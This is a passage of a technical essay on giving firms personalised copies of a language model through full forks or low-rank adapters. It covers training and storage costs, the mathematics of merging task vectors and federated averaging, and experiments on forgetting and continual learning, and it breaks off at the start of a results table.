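Later work extends the idea to other settings. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists EdgeLoRA, for devices with tight resource limits, and LoRA-Inlaid, which also stores numbers less precisely to save memory. It also describes FastLoRA, which does extra arithmetic to batch more efficiently and helps when many customers send requests at once. *ExpertWeave* (2025) covers adapters for particular experts, and *InfiniLoRA* (2026) covers serving that splits the work between machines.

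### What an adapter can learn

As Patel acknowledges, his argument that personal weights favour large organisations holds only if a copy learns more about a company than a low-rank adapter can store.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), an early comparison of adapters with full updates, covered programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with answers or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. The adapters generally learned less, but they also did less damage to earlier abilities. After training on the programming text, the fully updated model scored 0.545 on tests of those abilities, and the model with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617. In mathematics there was hardly any difference.

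*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, so the advantage did not come simply from learning less. The advantage disappeared when each training step changed the weights too much. Freezing the original weights does not prevent forgetting, because the adapter still changes what the network computes. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), an ordinary adapter caused a substantial loss of earlier ability. Penalising changes that were likely to do harm recovered about four percentage points, but stronger penalties made the model learn more slowly.

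Thinking Machines Lab came to a more favourable view of what adapters can learn. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, adapters that covered all layers learned as well as full updates. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter kept learning but less efficiently. Adapters also did worse than full updates when each training step used many examples.

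In reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and receives rewards, even rank-1 adapters matched full updates. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information a reward carries, about one bit when a whole attempt is marked right or wrong. Its mathematics test used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the test's 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million numbers.

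The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much capacity the accounting firm would need. Suppose each of its 50 staff produces 10,000 tokens of records and corrections on 250 days a year, or 125 million tokens in total. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text contains around one bit of information per token, and cites research in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. By this estimate, the 1.65 billion parameters in the DeepSeek V3 adapter could hold about 26 years of the firm's records. The two-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data, so the practical limit is probably lower, but the firm doesn't seem to need a full fork just to store its lessons.

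It is less clear whether an adapter can keep learning for years. The experiments trained adapters on fixed datasets, but a firm's clients and rules would change. In *Write small, learn forever* (2025), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues at the AI infrastructure company Baseten proposed rank-1 adapters for constant updating, but they opened by saying they no longer knew whether adapters were the right approach.

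### Training forks and keeping old versions

The computation for training a fork costs little. DeepSeek V3's pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, one pass through the accounting firm's 125 million tokens takes 22.5 chip-hours, or $45. Training an adapter instead takes slightly more than two thirds as much computation. Training normally involves three calculations of equal size for each weight matrix: running the input forward, passing the error back, and working out how to change the weights. With an adapter, the developer can skip nearly all of the third.

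Memory is a bigger obstacle. In DeepSeek's method, training keeps about 13 bytes for each parameter: one for the working weight, four for a more precise copy, four for the calculated change and four for running averages that steady the process. For 671 billion parameters, that is 8.7 terabytes, enough to fill 109 H100s, while serving the model takes nine. Thinking Machines Lab says that updating all the weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. A developer could train full forks one after another on the same large cluster, spending about twelve minutes on each firm's year of records, but couldn't easily let every fork learn continuously.

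Learning by trial and error costs more than learning from records, because the model has to generate many attempts. DeepSeek V3's fine-tuning, which included reinforcement learning, took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, not counting the experiments that preceded it. The same amount of fine-tuning for each of 1,000 firms would cost $10 million. People would also have to prepare the data and test each fork, which could easily cost more than the chip time.

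A developer needs old versions to undo a bad update. If it saves a full fork for one firm every week, the versions take up 35 terabytes after a year and cost about $700 a month to store, at $20 per terabyte per month. A year of weekly adapters takes up 172 gigabytes and costs less than $4 a month. The developer could delete some of the older versions, but it might then have to discard several good months of learning to undo one bad week.

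### Which customers could afford what

An individual or small office would normally start with a memory store, because it needs no training and the customer can take the notes to another supplier. But if a model reads 10,000 tokens of notes with every request, reading their cache takes several times as long as reading the request's share of the weights in a full batch. An adapter that replaced those notes would cut the reading by more than four fifths. Even a small firm could therefore afford an adapter, provided its supplier already served many customers from the same pretrained model and could train and test adapters largely automatically.

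Full forks make most sense for companies that keep about 1,000 or more requests running at once, where the cost per token is less than doubled. A firm with 50 staff could justify paying for a fork if it clearly did better than an adapter, especially for work that can wait until night. A model several times larger than DeepSeek V3 would need proportionally more chips at minimum, and few 50-person firms could justify the cost.

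## Theory: when changes to separate copies can be added together

A fork or an adapter helps only the firm that trained it until the developer finds a way to pass on what it learned. The easiest way is to merge the weights by arithmetic, which needs no further training and no access to the firms' records. Examples with one or two weights are enough to explain when merging preserves what was learned.

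### Adding and averaging task vectors

Each fork's weights are θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, the pretrained state plus a task vector, and the simplest merges all have the form

θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Setting λ to 1/n gives the average of the n forks, and setting it to 1 adds every change at full strength. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced task vectors, also subtracted them to weaken an unwanted behaviour. A developer can choose a separate λ for each fork, as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) does in its analysis of transformers, the kind of network used in most language models.

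Suppose a model has just two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. One firm's fork has to learn to spot doubled invoices, and another's has to learn to spot wrong dates in contracts. A loss measures how badly a model does a task, with 0 for perfect work. Let the two losses be

invoice loss = (x − 1)² + 0.1y²

date loss = (y − 1)² + 0.1x²

The pretrained model has a loss of 1 on both tasks. Training takes the invoice fork to (1, 0) and the date fork to (0, 1). Each fork then has zero loss on its own task and a slightly higher loss than before on the other's. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.275 on each task, while their sum, (1, 1), has a loss of 0.1 on each. Training one model on both firms' data would have led to about (0.91, 0.91), with a loss of 0.091 on each task, so adding the task vectors is nearly as good.

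Adding works well in this case because the invoice task depends strongly on x and only weakly on y. The same idea applies to larger models. Let Hᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of fork i's loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction around the fork's weights. If the fork has reached a minimum, a merge that moves its weights by δᵢ = θ_new − θᵢ raises its loss by about

½ δᵢᵀ Hᵢ δᵢ

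When the developer adds all the task vectors at full strength, δᵢ is the sum of the other forks' task vectors, so interference is small if those vectors lie in directions that hardly affect task i. Task vectors can interfere even when they are at right angles. If the 0.1 in both losses were 1, the two task vectors would still be at right angles, but adding them would leave each loss at 1, no better than before training.

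Interference that is slight between two forks can also become severe among many. Suppose n firms each need to move a different weight from 0 to 1, and each firm's loss is the squared error in its own weight plus 0.1 times the square of every other firm's weight. Adding all the changes gives each firm a loss of 0.1 × (n − 1). With 11 firms, this equals the pretrained model's loss of 1, and with 1,000 firms it is about 100 times higher. Averaging 1,000 forks makes each change so small that the loss only falls to 0.998. Scaling the summed changes by the best λ only lowers it to 0.99.

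Training on all the data at once would arrive at the same weights in this example, so it would do no better. The tasks conflict, and the model has too few weights to satisfy them all. Real networks, with billions of weights, have much more room, but Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone note in their tutorial *Model Merging* that merged models still do worse as the number of tasks grows.

### Lessons that contradict each other

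Two firms may need the same weight to move in opposite directions. Suppose the two firms that book a yearly software licence in different ways have losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², where x is the weight. Starting from 0, their forks reach 1 and −1. The task vectors cancel, so averaging or adding them returns the weight to 0, and the merged model loses what each fork learned. Joint training on both losses would also end at 0.

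No merging method can store two values in one weight, but one value might be enough if the model's input identifies the firm. Let s be 1 for the first firm and −1 for the second, and let the model's output be s × x instead of x. Setting x to 1 then gives each firm the answer it wants. In practice, s could come from a note in the input about the firm's house rules. The shared weights would hold the general skill of following such rules, and each firm would keep its own rule.

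Some merging methods settle contradictions by a vote. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), describes one called TIES-Merging. It discards the smallest changes in each task vector, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If two firms' forks reach 1 and a third reaches −1, this gives x = 1. The loss is then 0 for the two majority firms and 4 for the third, compared with 1 for the pretrained model. A plain average would give a loss of 0.44 for each majority firm and 1.78 for the third. A vote may discard noise well, but it could also overwrite an unusual house rule that is correct for the firm that uses it.

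### Good forks with a bad average

Merging can fail even when two forks have learned exactly the same thing. If the loss is (x² − 1)², forks at 1 and −1 are both perfect, but their average is 0, which has a loss of 1. Researchers measure this problem by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. For forks A and B with a common loss L, the loss barrier is

max over α from 0 to 1 of L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

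Two networks have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. The forks at 1 and −1 have a barrier of 1. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses a slightly different formula, which weights the endpoints by position on the line, and notes that barriers are usually highest at the midpoint, where the plain average lies.

A low barrier doesn't guarantee a useful merge. In the software licence example, the mean of the two firms' losses is x² + 1, which is 2 at either fork and 1 halfway between them, so there is no barrier, yet the merged model has learned nothing. Linear connectivity only means the merged model won't be much worse overall than the forks.

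The forks at 1 and −1 are incompatible because x² is the same for both, so they store one function in two different ways. Neural networks have a great many such duplicates because the units in a layer have no natural order. Suppose a small network calculates what a client owes minus what he has paid. In network A, the first unit receives the amount owed, the second receives the amount paid, and the output is the first minus the second. Network B is the same except that the two units are swapped, along with their output weights, so it gives the same results. If the developer averages the two networks' weights, each unit receives half of both amounts, the output weights cancel to zero, and the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

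In general, if a layer has incoming weights W₁ and outgoing weights W₂, and φ is the function that each unit applies to its input z, then

W₂ φ(W₁z) = (W₂Pᵀ) φ(PW₁z)

for any matrix P that reorders the units. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and the numbers for separate layers multiply.

Crisostomi recounts a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most trained solutions would have no barrier between them if their units were in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues built on this with Git Re-Basin, which reorders one network's units to match another's before averaging. It can match units by their responses to the same data, match them by their weights, or search for the order that gives the best average. With three or more networks, the pairwise matches can be inconsistent, so applying them from network A to B to C and back to A doesn't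 restore the original order. Crisostomi's method avoids this by matching every network to one common order.

### Why a common start helps

Copies of one pretrained model mostly inherit the same arrangement of units. In the example with loss (x² − 1)², two copies that start at x = 0.2 both move to 1, so their average also has zero loss. If they start at exactly 0, where the slope is zero, small random differences in training can send one toward 1 and the other toward −1.

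Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained pairs of copies on the same images, but with different random orders and alterations. When they split the copies before any training, networks partway along the line between the finished copies did no better than random guessing, except for the smallest networks. But when they trained a network for a while before copying it, the finished copies were linearly connected. This shared training had to last about 3% of the total for ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Training the copies for longer after the split made no difference in the two networks where they tested it.

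This is encouraging for forks that learn separately for a long time, but two accounting firms' records differ in more than their order. McMahan, Moore and colleagues came a little closer to that situation in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), where they trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging their weights worked very badly when the networks started from different random weights. When they started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. But both networks were learning the same task from the same kind of images.

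Adapters bring a further complication. Raffel and colleagues note that transformers have continuous symmetries as well as reorderings, and an adapter's two matrices have one too. For any invertible matrix R, the product BA equals (BR)(R⁻¹A), so two adapters can make the same change with very different numbers in B and A. If the developer averages the matrices separately, it gets

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

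Neither firm trained the last two products. The developer should first multiply each firm's matrices to get that firm's task vector, then average the task vectors. The average may no longer fit in a small adapter, but the developer can add it directly to the shared weights.

### Why small changes combine well

Hinton's argument that identical agents can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes has an exact version for very short training. If fork i takes one training step on all its data, with learning rate η, its task vector is

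τᵢ = −η∇Lᵢ(θ₀)

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of its loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The sum of these task vectors is exactly the step that one model would take on the sum of the losses. The forks and the jointly trained model begin to differ at the next step, because each fork now calculates its gradient from different weights.

Crisostomi proves that the difference is then of order η² and depends on the curvature of the losses. For two steps and an average of n forks, it works out as

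(η²/n) × Σ Hᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

plus smaller terms. Here gᵢ and Hᵢ are the gradient and second derivatives of loss i at the pretrained state, and ḡ is the average gradient. The difference disappears if all the firms' gradients are equal, or if all their losses curve in the same way. It can grow when firms pull in different directions and are sensitive to different weights.

The proof assumes that every step uses all the data and the same learning rate. Extending it to the methods developers normally use is still an open problem. In Crisostomi's experiments, the direction of a task vector changed gradually during training. The task vector after one pass through the data had a cosine above 0.8 with the one after two passes and above 0.6 with the one after ten, where 1 means the same direction.

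*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a less favourable result for one small model. In advance, the project set out ten predictions based on theories of merging. Seven failed, two held at least partly and one was untestable. One failed prediction was that joint training would change the weights in much the same direction as the average of the specialists. The cosine between the two directions was 0.45, below the predicted 0.5, while a run with a different random seed gave 0.60.

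Small changes also help because a network responds to them almost linearly. For an input z, its output f is then approximately

f(z; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀) · τ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If this were exact, the effects of several task vectors on the output would simply add up. Adding the date lesson would still leave the invoice answers alone only if its task vector had no effect on invoice inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call this separation weight disentanglement, and Crisostomi describes it as something that emerges from large-scale pretraining.

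Linearity explains only part of why adding task vectors works. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), replacing fine-tuned image models with linear approximations made the merged models less accurate. The linear versions started out less accurate but kept more of that accuracy after merging, which suggests less interference.

### Federated averaging and client drift

A developer can keep the changes small by merging often. McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging does this in repeated rounds:

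1. The server sends the current shared weights θ to a group of clients, which could be phones or firms.
2. Each client k starts from θ and takes several training steps on its own data, θₖ ← θₖ − η∇Lₖ(θₖ).
3. The server replaces θ with the average Σ(nₖ/n)θₖ, where nₖ is the number of client k's examples and n is the group's total.

If each client takes one step per round using all its data, averaging the clients' models is the same as ordinary training on the combined data. Taking more steps per round can reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues divided images of digits among 100 clients at random and trained a network to 99% accuracy. This took 626 rounds with one step per round and 18 with about 1,200. When most clients had images of only two of the ten digits, it took 483 rounds with one step per round, 1,000 with five, and 173 with about 1,200.

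When clients have different data, local training is less useful because each client moves towards the weights that are best for it alone, a problem called client drift. The average of those weights is usually not the best set for everyone. In the example of doubled invoices and wrong dates, the best shared weights are (0.91, 0.91). But if both forks train to convergence in every round, they return to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average stays at (0.5, 0.5) no matter how many rounds they run. The table gives the results for intermediate cases with a learning rate of 0.1.

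| Steps between merges | Where x and y both settle | Each firm's loss | Merges to get 99% of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.098 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.244 | 2 |
| Until training finishes | 0.50 | 0.275 | 1 |

Ten steps between merges seems a good compromise, since it saves 34 merges and loses very little accuracy. Waiting a hundred steps loses most of the benefit of repeated merging. Real networks have more complicated loss functions, but their drift can also be severe. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), giving each client only one class of images lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image collection by up to 51 percentage points. Even when training started from a pretrained network, federated averaging on such data lowered the network's accuracy.

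### What the convergence results assume

*On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that federated averaging reaches the best shared weights under four assumptions. The proof assumes that each client's loss is smooth (its slope doesn't change too abruptly) and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and that the gradients and their random variation stay within fixed limits. As clients take more steps per round, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy first falls and then rises.

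The proof also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. Li and colleagues construct a case in which a fixed learning rate η and E steps per round leave the shared weights at least order η(E − 1) away from the best ones. A learning rate that approaches zero removes the drift, but a copy that is supposed to keep learning would then be almost unable to learn a new tax rule next year.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, don't need bowl-shaped losses for all their results, but they limit how much clients may disagree. With N clients, losses fᵢ and average loss f, they assume that

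(1/N) × Σ‖∇fᵢ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(θ)‖²

for some constants G and B and all weights θ. At the best shared weights, ∇f is zero, so G limits how strongly the clients still pull in different directions there. The smallest possible value of G at that point is about 0.26 for the invoice and date tasks and 2 for the two licence rules. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that, for some bowl-shaped losses, the remaining error after R rounds is at least of order G²/R². In those cases, cutting the error to a hundredth takes about ten times as many rounds, even when every client takes part and there is no random noise.

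SCAFFOLD, their remedy, corrects each local step:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η(∇fᵢ(θᵢ) − cᵢ + c)

The term cᵢ estimates the client's own gradient, and c is the average over all clients. Subtracting cᵢ and adding c makes each client move roughly as if it had everyone's data. In the invoice and date example, any version that converges reaches (0.91, 0.91), however many steps the firms take between merges. But the correction removes much of what makes a private fork useful. The accounting firm wants its copy to adapt to its own customers, even though that adaptation counts as drift for the shared model.

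### What weeks of separate learning would strain

The number and size of the updates matter more than the time that passes. The accounting firm with 50 staff produces roughly 10 million tokens of records and corrections a month. If each update uses 32,000 tokens, that is a little over 300 updates, fewer than the 1,200 per round in some of McMahan and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used tiny networks and returned every client to the same weights after each round, so they don't show that a month is safe. A heavy user could also make many more updates in a month.

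The assumption of fixed losses would also become less realistic over weeks of real work. The convergence proofs treat each copy's data as coming from an unchanging source, but firms gain clients and change their rules, so the best shared weights may have moved by the time of a merge. The losses of neural networks are not convex even at the start, so a developer has to rely on the shared pretrained state to keep forks in a connected region. The forks move further from that state if firms keep training them after a merge instead of restarting from the new shared weights.

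Merging is also harder when copies have learned unequal amounts. *DisTaC* (2025) identifies differences in task vector length as one of the main sources of interference, along with copies that have low confidence in their answers. By the formula ½δᵀHδ, doubling the length of all the other copies' task vectors quadruples the damage to one copy. The changes from a copy that has trained heavily for a year could therefore overwhelm the changes from one that started last week. Shrinking the longer task vector protects what the newer copy learned but may weaken what the older one learned over the year.

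Firms also won't all finish learning at the same time. *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* (Qiu, Wu and Tan, 2026) considers a developer that merges forks as they arrive. One method keeps only the part of each new task vector that is at right angles to earlier changes. But a model of fixed size eventually runs out of unused directions, and new merges then weaken what it learned from earlier forks. For example, if no two adapters may respond to the same direction, a layer with 4,096 inputs has room for only 128 adapters of rank 32, far too few for 1,000 firms. Adapters that have learned similar skills could share directions, so the practical limit may be higher. The developer could instead add a separate expert for each new fork, but the model would then grow with the number of firms. The paper proposes adding an expert only when the new fork differs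 enough from the existing experts.

Recent work gives reasons to doubt that one can predict from the forks' weights alone which forks are compatible. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) examines combinations of tasks for which merging fails badly even though each fork works well alone. Conflicts between the forks' weights hardly predicted these failures, while incompatibility between their hidden states, the numbers that a network calculates between its input and its output, predicted them much better.

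Its theory explains why a better merging formula might not help. Suppose the forks' hidden states for one task are at most a distance Δ apart, in a space of d dimensions. The smallest squared error that a single compromise can achieve is then bounded by

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

For two forks, the best compromise lies halfway between their states, with a squared error of Δ²/4. With many forks that differ in many directions, the error can approach Δ²/2. If that error is too large for the tasks, the forks need separate hidden states, and therefore some way to tell the model which firm's task it is doing.

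*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) looks for warning signs of a failed merge by comparing pairs of models on several measures, including the angle between their task vectors and the vectors' relative lengths. Which measures are useful may depend on the merging method. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis in which the measures that predicted success overlapped by only 46.7% between methods. Whether a higher value was good or bad was the same between methods only 55.3% of the time. A developer would therefore have to test a merged model on every contributing firm's tasks before sending it out, which requires test cases that the firms may not want to share.

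## Experiments on one copy that keeps learning

Merging can pass on only what the forks have learned, so each fork first has to learn from its own work without getting worse at other things. The accounting firm's copy might learn to spot duplicate invoices but forget some tax law, which is called catastrophic forgetting. After long training, it might become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It might also learn too slowly, needing dozens of examples where a new employee needs one correction. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, freezing a copy's weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning.

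### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, by going through 1,200 photographs 250 times. The tasks stayed equally hard, so falling scores meant that the network was getting worse at learning. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, and some did worse.

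Another of their tests is closer to a fork that takes on new duties while keeping its old ones. A network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The old network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds of object and ended up 5% less accurate. Forgetting could not explain this, because the old network kept training on all the earlier images. In a third test, a simulated ant learned to walk by trial and error. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time.

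Many of the networks' units had become almost inactive. Continual backpropagation addresses this by estimating how much each unit contributes and occasionally replacing the least useful one. The new unit gets random incoming weights, and outgoing weights of zero so that it doesn't disturb the network at first. Replacing one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-object test. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. So a network doesn't have to grow rigid with experience in the way that Hanson expects emulated minds to.

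Researchers have since tried other rules for resetting units, as well as random noise, limits on the size of weights, and new kinds of unit. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models read 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, one language after another, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. Every model eventually got worse at this, the 12-million-parameter model after the first cycle and the 83-million one after the seventh. The decline began after about

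T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

tasks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens. The effect was fairly small, and it also appeared when smaller models read all the languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining.

At 125 million tokens a year, the accounting firm would need 40 years to produce enough tokens for even one of these tasks, so by token count its fork has little risk of losing plasticity from its own training. But token count may be the wrong measure. Dohare and colleagues' classifiers had seen only 2.4 million training images by the 2,000th task, though they saw each one 250 times. A fork that trains repeatedly on a few corrections, or learns by trial and error, could lose plasticity much sooner than its token count suggests.

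### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the developer mixes stored old examples into each training batch so that every update has to suit both old and new material. Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, points out that replaying one old example for every new one doubles the computation. He tried using few old examples during each new task on an image model, then training on old examples alone in a separate phase. This reached the same performance with up to 55% fewer replayed examples. Language models may need little replay too. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when old data made up only 10% of the mix.

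The accounting firm doesn't have the model's original training data, but its copy can write substitutes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 2 million parameters that learned four operations on three-digit numbers, including addition and sorting, one after another. When it also trained on its own generated examples of the old operations, it forgot nothing. Covering everything a large model can do would be harder than covering four operations, because nobody could list all its abilities.

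Some old examples need more practice than others. *When to Review* (2026) argues that choosing them at random wastes effort on material the model still remembers, and adapts the spaced repetition of flashcard programs to decide what to repeat. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting on an old example x as

ρ(x) = ℓ(x; θ) − ℓ(x; θ₀)

where ℓ is the error in predicting the text, θ the current weights and θ₀ the pretrained weights. The method replays more when this difference grows. It can detect only the forgetting that affects the stored examples, so a store with no payroll questions gives no warning when the accountants' copy forgets payroll.

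### Updating only a few weights

Replay also gets more expensive as a copy gains experience, because there is more to rehearse. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, avoided it by changing very few weights at a time. In the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they replaced one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each batch of new text, the method counts how often the model uses slot i and gives the slot a score:

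score = (share of this batch's uses) × log[(|B| + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)]

Here |B| is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, and bᵢ is how many use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, because changing it could damage general abilities. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main test).

Lin and colleagues used sparse updates to teach the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on other general knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with a low-rank adapter and 89% when training could change all the weights. Neither of those methods taught the model more of the new facts. A simpler update rule accounted for part of the advantage, but sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used the same rule. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the approach to models that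 had no such memory in pretraining, again with minimal forgetting. These experiments mostly tested facts, and a bookkeeping skill might involve too many of the model's general-purpose weights to fit into a few hundred rarely used slots.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that somebody else wrote, which can pull it far from its usual way of responding. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used one model as both student and teacher:

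1. The student receives a question x and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with an expert's example c in its context, gives its probabilities for each next word of that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student learns to respond as if it had seen the example.

The changes stay fairly small because the teacher is still the same model. On a tool-use task, the behaviour of a model trained by ordinary imitation differed from the original model's about twice as much as the teacher's did. Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. The model kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but quickly lost the earlier ones with ordinary fine-tuning.

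They also used news articles to teach the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. After continued training on the articles, the model got only 9% of answers fully right. It got 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles, and 89% after self-distillation. A model that simply had the correct article in its context got 91%, so for plain facts a good memory store may work just as well as training.

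The 9% shows how slowly models learn from plain text. The question-and-answer set was about five times as long as the articles, and Lin and colleagues restated each trivia fact 64 ways to fill one batch. If an accountant corrects the copy once, the system would probably have to turn that correction into many varied examples before training on it. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at using examples to be a good teacher.

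The evidence is mixed on whether self-distillation protects old skills over a longer sequence of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method called SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. After training on one set of programming problems, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from 33% to 56%, while GRPO raised it to 45%. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before this training. The GRPO model finished above its starting score in every category.

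Wang and colleagues explain that rewarding correct answers lets the model change only what success requires, while a teacher's target for every word also passes on the teacher's phrasing, formatting and mistakes, which accumulate from task to task. They found the most damage in subjects related to the training that didn't benefit from it. After mathematics training with SDPO, scores on logic puzzles fell from 82% to 75%, while tool use improved slightly. By analogy, a copy that works on invoices for months might lose more of its skill at payroll than at French.

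### Scaling back an update

After training, a developer can also reduce forgetting by scaling down a copy's task vector before adding it to the old weights. Halving the task vector of the mathematics-trained SDPO model restored most of the performance it had lost on hard science questions, but made it somewhat worse at mathematics.

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan built on this idea in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen3 reasoning models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems the models had almost never solved in 16 attempts. Before they scaled back the updates, neither ordinary fine-tuning nor self-distillation beat the original model. Scaling back the updates improved both methods and removed self-distillation's advantage.

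Their full method, grafting, trains an earlier version of the model, then scales the resulting change and adds it to the finished one. It can also leave out the parts of the change that would most affect old abilities. On the smaller model, it was the only method that clearly improved on the original. On the larger one, both grafting and ordinary fine-tuning beat self-distillation. Grafting also trained about ten times faster, because the model didn't have to write answers during training.

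Wu and colleagues use a simple network, with one expert for an old task and one for a new task, to explain the benefit of starting from an earlier version of a model. If the network sends a share ε of the new task's input through the old expert, training changes the old expert's weights by ε/(1 − ε) times as much as the new one's. This is 43% for ε = 0.3 and 11% for ε = 0.1. They argue that the developer's finishing stages raise ε by making the model treat unfamiliar tasks like the ones it has just practised. In OLMo-3-7B, each finishing stage made further fine-tuning less successful, so the model that customers receive may be harder to teach than earlier versions.

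In another test, grafting taught the smaller model 1,125 invented facts almost perfectly without lowering its mathematics scores. Self-distillation also preserved the scores but taught the model fewer facts. Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for new facts, perhaps because their model was larger. The evidence on forgetting is limited because all the methods trained on 1,533 mathematics solutions alongside the facts, which probably worked as replay. Each model also learned only one batch of material, whereas SDPO's worst losses appeared after training on several subjects.

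### When to discard a fork and start again

According to Dohare and colleagues, the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on everything. Doing this for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, but a fork can restart from the pretrained state instead. If the accounting firm's copy restarted every month and trained once on all the records so far, it would process about 6.9 billion tokens over three years. The chip time would cost roughly $2,500 at the rate used earlier, compared with $135 for training only on each month's new records. Testing the 36 new forks could easily cost more than the chip time.

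A restart lets the developer mix January's lessons with December's, so the later ones don't overwrite the earlier ones. It also removes accumulated damage and lets the firm leave out lessons about rules and clients that no longer matter. Continuing with the old fork makes more sense when the firm has deleted its records, or when the copy learned by trial and error and nobody stored the attempts. Grafting might offer a middle way between restarting and continuing when the developer releases a new version based on the same pretraining, since it shows that a change learned on one version can work on another.

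The choice of training records also matters. Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *From Acting to Learning*, trained 288 copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each starting from the original weights. The records came from two pools of successful actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In the main comparison, each copy trained three times on each of 256 different records. The best selection rule computed how each record would change the weights and chose the records whose changes best matched those from 40 example actions. The table gives the share of tasks that the copies completed.

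| Selection rule | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 1, reserved tasks | Pool 2, reserved tasks |
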